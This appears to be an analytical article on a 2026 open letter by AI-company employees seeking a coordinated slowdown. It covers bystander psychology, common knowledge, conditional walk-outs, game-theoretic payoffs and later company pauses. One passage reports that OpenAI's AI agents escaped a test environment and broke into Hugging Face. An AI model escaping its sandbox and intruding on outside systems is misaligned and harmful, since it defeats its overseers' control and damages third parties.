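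The count reached 1,224 the next day. Notebookcheck found 1,293 names on the morning of 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. So the letter gained 90 names in about a day, then 69, then only 31 in the next three days. The launch doesn't seem to have set off a cascade of signatures from hesitant colleagues. But the letter had circulated privately beforehand, so most people willing to sign may already have done so.

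### Why worried people keep quiet

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people react to a possible emergency when others are present. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. The researchers waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
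|---|---|
| One student | 18 times out of 24 (75%) |
| Three students | 3 times out of 8 (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 time out of 10 (10%) |

If each of the three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

but it happened in only three groups of eight. The samples were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Latané and Darley thought that each student looked at the others to find out whether the smoke was serious while trying to appear calm. All three therefore saw two calm people and concluded that nothing was wrong. Afterwards, students who had not reported it said they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

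Yudkowsky used the experiment in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. An alarm is useful because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that people waiting for such an alarm about AI would never get one.

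In July 2026, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The news was somewhat like an alarm, because everyone in the industry heard it at once. But we can't attribute the letter to the break-in, because Anthropic had been calling for a way to pause since June.

The smoke experiment also explains only part of the silence at AI companies. The students may have misread one another, whereas many AI researchers had said in a 2023 survey that they were worried. Employees have other reasons to keep quiet. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. An employee may also stay silent because her visa depends on her job. A list of worried colleagues can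 show her that she is not the only one worried, but it eases a fear of losing her job only if her employer is less willing to punish a thousand people than one.

### What a public list changes

Two signatories gave creating common knowledge as a reason for the letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every company, in China as well as America, see that the others also think they need to slow down.

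A list of names is better than a survey at showing employees of different AI companies that they share a concern. An OpenAI researcher who reads in a survey that many experts are worried doesn't know whether any of them work at Anthropic. On the list, she can see the name of Anthropic's chief executive, and she knows that he can see the name of OpenAI's chief scientist.

The wording suits both Hadfield and Carroll, so everyone who reads it now knows that each signatory wants the option of slowing down, but not whether any of them would use it. Readers would have learned more about each signatory from a stronger text, but fewer people would have signed it.

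Signing the list also doesn't commit anyone to act. Someone could sign it and then train a larger model without breaking her word. One refusal therefore can't end the letter, whereas one refusal was enough to end the physicists' agreement of 1939, because that agreement required laboratories to withhold papers.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, and gave OpenAI as an example. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The 2026 letter made no threat and was aimed at a government, and about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed it. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought it would still be very useful, because policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves and a public warning from experts gives them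 cover to act.

### What each act costs

Signing a letter is only one of the things that a worried employee can do, and it is one of the cheapest.

| Act | What it costs her | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signing anonymously | Very little, unless her employer finds out | How many people agree |
| Signing by name | Possible trouble at work, or possibly approval | Who agrees, and where they work |
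| Pledging to walk out if enough others do | Nothing at first, then pay and perhaps her job | How many people would act together |
| Resigning | Her salary, any shares she has not yet earned, and her influence inside the company | That one person was willing to pay this price |

Signing by name is riskier at some companies than at others. Anthropic's chief executive signed too, so an ambitious employee there might add her name without being worried. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" on the day the letter appeared. Suppose that 40% of worried employees and 10% of the others sign at Anthropic, while 5% and 0.5% do at Meta. Worried employees are then four times as likely as the others to sign at Anthropic, and ten times as likely at Meta. A far smaller share of Meta's employees would sign, but each signature would be stronger evidence that the signer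 was worried.

Nearly a quarter of the signatories at launch were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others probably thought signing even this mild statement could get them into trouble.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed the letter by name, resigned in September before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Few people would give up their shares for a belief they did not hold. But resignations can leave a company less cautious. If ten of the 30 worried people on a team of 100 leave, and the company hires ten people who aren't worried, the worried share of the team falls from 30% to 20%.

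### A walk-out that depends on others

A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes that employees promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* people at every leading company make the same promise, so that no one has to act alone. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

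The post doesn't specify either number. The first step would be to survey employees to find out whether any version of the promise would attract them. If one did, a website would collect signers' real names and keep them secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the companies. Employees taking part in the walkout could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

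The website would have to verify people's employment without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no way to do this without risk. People who walked out against orders could lose their jobs. Those on certain American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and employees in China might face worse than dismissal. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on.

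Choosing *N* would also be hard, because a low threshold could start a walk-out that achieves little and a high one might never be met. The post suggests including seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The July letter had at least 62 names from each of four of these companies and only 18 from all other companies combined. If *N* had been 50, the other three could not have met it, even though signing a letter is much easier than walking out. Yet 50 people are less than 1% of Anthropic's staff, so their absence might hardly slow the company down unless they did unusually important work.

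Leaving out the reluctant companies leads to another difficulty. One commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. To see why, suppose that the leading companies stop completely for *K* months while a rival *g* months behind carries on at the usual speed. The rival catches up after *g* months and then moves ahead, so the most advanced AI in the world is delayed by

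the smaller of *K* and *g*

If a less trusted company is four months behind the leaders, a year-long walk-out would delay AI progress by only four months, and that company would be in front for the other eight. A three-month walk-out would delay progress by the full three months and leave the same companies in the lead. The objection is therefore strong against a long walk-out but weak against a short one. It is also weaker if the rival relies on copying the leaders, because the rival would then slow down when they did.

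Employees may not have this power for long. The same commenter suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author thought that companies still needed their researchers but agreed that the opportunity might be ending. In June, Anthropic said its AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

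Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". If that is right, reassuring each company that the others will slow down would be useless, and only changing the payoffs would help.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, doubts that the race has to be like this. In his example, your country and another are each trying to build superintelligent AI. If yours rushes and gets there first, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out. If the other gets there first, the chance is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%.

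To turn these figures into payoffs, suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, surviving in a world your side leads is worth 10, and surviving in a world your rival leads is worth 6. If both sides go slowly, neither dominates and survival is worth 8. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The last column uses the same values with risks a tenth as large.

| What happens | Carlsmith's risks | A tenth of those risks |
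|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| You go slowly, your rival rushes | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| You rush, your rival goes slowly | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Both rush | 3.7 | 7.6 |

With Carlsmith's risks, this is a stag hunt, so you do best by matching your rival. If your rival goes slowly, you get 7.2 by going slowly and 5.0 by rushing. If your rival rushes, you get 2.4 by going slowly and 3.7 by rushing. Going slowly is therefore the better choice if you think your rival is at least 37% likely to do the same. With the smaller risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is better whatever your rival does, although both sides would do better if both went slowly (7.9) than if both rushed (7.6).

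So two people who want the same things can face different games if they disagree about the danger. With these values, and a 10% risk if both go slowly, the race is a stag hunt only if rushing alone carries a risk above 28%. The values matter too, since someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's risk figures is still in a prisoner's dilemma if she thinks a shared future is worth less than about 56% of a future her own side leads.

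This may help explain why employees were willing to ask for something their companies had not arranged. An engineer faces the same chance of extinction as her company's largest shareholder but gains much less if the company wins, so she could be in a stag hunt with engineers at other companies while their employers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Carlsmith warns that some players may fit neither game. A leader who sees no serious danger has little reason to slow down, even if everyone else does, and might not want an agreement at all. One such leader can make the joint slowdown fail. Even without such a leader, trust has to be high when there are many companies. If each of four rivals is 80% likely to slow down, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is about 41%, just above the 37% threshold.

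### What verification would change

In a stag hunt, inspections only have to give each company good evidence that the others are going slowly.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to make cheating unprofitable. With the smaller risks, a company that secretly rushes gets 9.5 as long as its rival goes on slowly. But if inspectors catch it early, the rival starts rushing too, and it gets only about 7.6. If *d* is the probability that they catch it in time, cheating doesn't pay when

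9.5(1 − *d*) + 7.57*d* ≤ 7.92

that is, when *d* is at least about 82%. So even a true prisoner's dilemma isn't hopeless if inspections are good enough, and the tools that the letter asks for could matter in either game.

Nolan reports that companies want a neutral, government-backed body to confirm that any slowdown is real and hold everyone to the same rules. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four possible arrangements, from voluntary pauses to legally required ones. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several companies, which all agree to pause if any model fails. American companies might need legal permission for such a deal, because competition law limits what rivals can agree to. One of Google's signatories mentioned this as an obstacle.

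O'Callahan thinks Americans can check on China's leading AI companies more easily than the Chinese can check on America's. The Chinese companies' strategy is to publish their models, so everyone would notice if they stopped. But published models only show what a company has finished, and an inspector would also need to know what it was training in private.

### What the leaders said and what they did

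By the time of the letter, company leaders had been making conditional statements for six months. Later that year, some began to act without waiting for their rivals.

| 2026 | What leaders said | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis would support a pause if everyone paused | Nothing that depended on the statement |
| June | Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause | Nothing that depended on the statement |
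| July | Altman said the world might have to pace AI development | OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in |
| September | Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed | Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them |
| November | Amodei asked for a law | Anthropic put off training its next model |

OpenAI's pause in July followed an accident at the company, so the pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down for the sake of an agreement. In August several companies seemed to be holding back at once. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to set up a "Mutually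 Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and then cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match that commitment. Musk posted that "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down. By early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it would allow evaluators in some form.

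Going first worked here on a small scale. A company loses little by letting in evaluators if nobody follows, so Anthropic didn't need to know what OpenAI would do. Going first is harder with a long pause, because a company that stops alone for a year may lose its position.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

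Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A company that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety without trusting anyone, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a typical lead, and a company has little more time than that to use.

Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic gave up. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress to resume. TechTrenches had dismissed Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That complaint doesn't apply to the new delay, which doesn't depend on rivals. TechTrenches also accepts that Anthropic really did delay something,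 because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risks.

Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, although some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day. Because the company ended up worth more, the delay is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

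The delay was also small compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks had before. Anthropic's rivals also kept going, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions new models from OpenAI and Google that November. Anthropic had released two of its own.

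Amodei ruled out stopping altogether, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can build AI safely and must not let authoritarian states build it first. He also thinks voluntary steps are not enough, and wants a law that would block training or release when a model becomes more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. In terms of the two games, he is asking the government to change the payoffs. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if it sets a good example on safety.

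Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI could become. OpenAI had also published figures on how well its basic models predict text, and suggested that companies use these figures as a shared measure of progress. That would make an agreement easier to write, but someone would still have to check each company's figures.

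Three days later, the White House met with six companies that had signed its voluntary AI safety accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The six included SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so the company most obviously missing from the employees' letter had agreed to an audit. The auditors will monitor the models' safety, but none of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop models.
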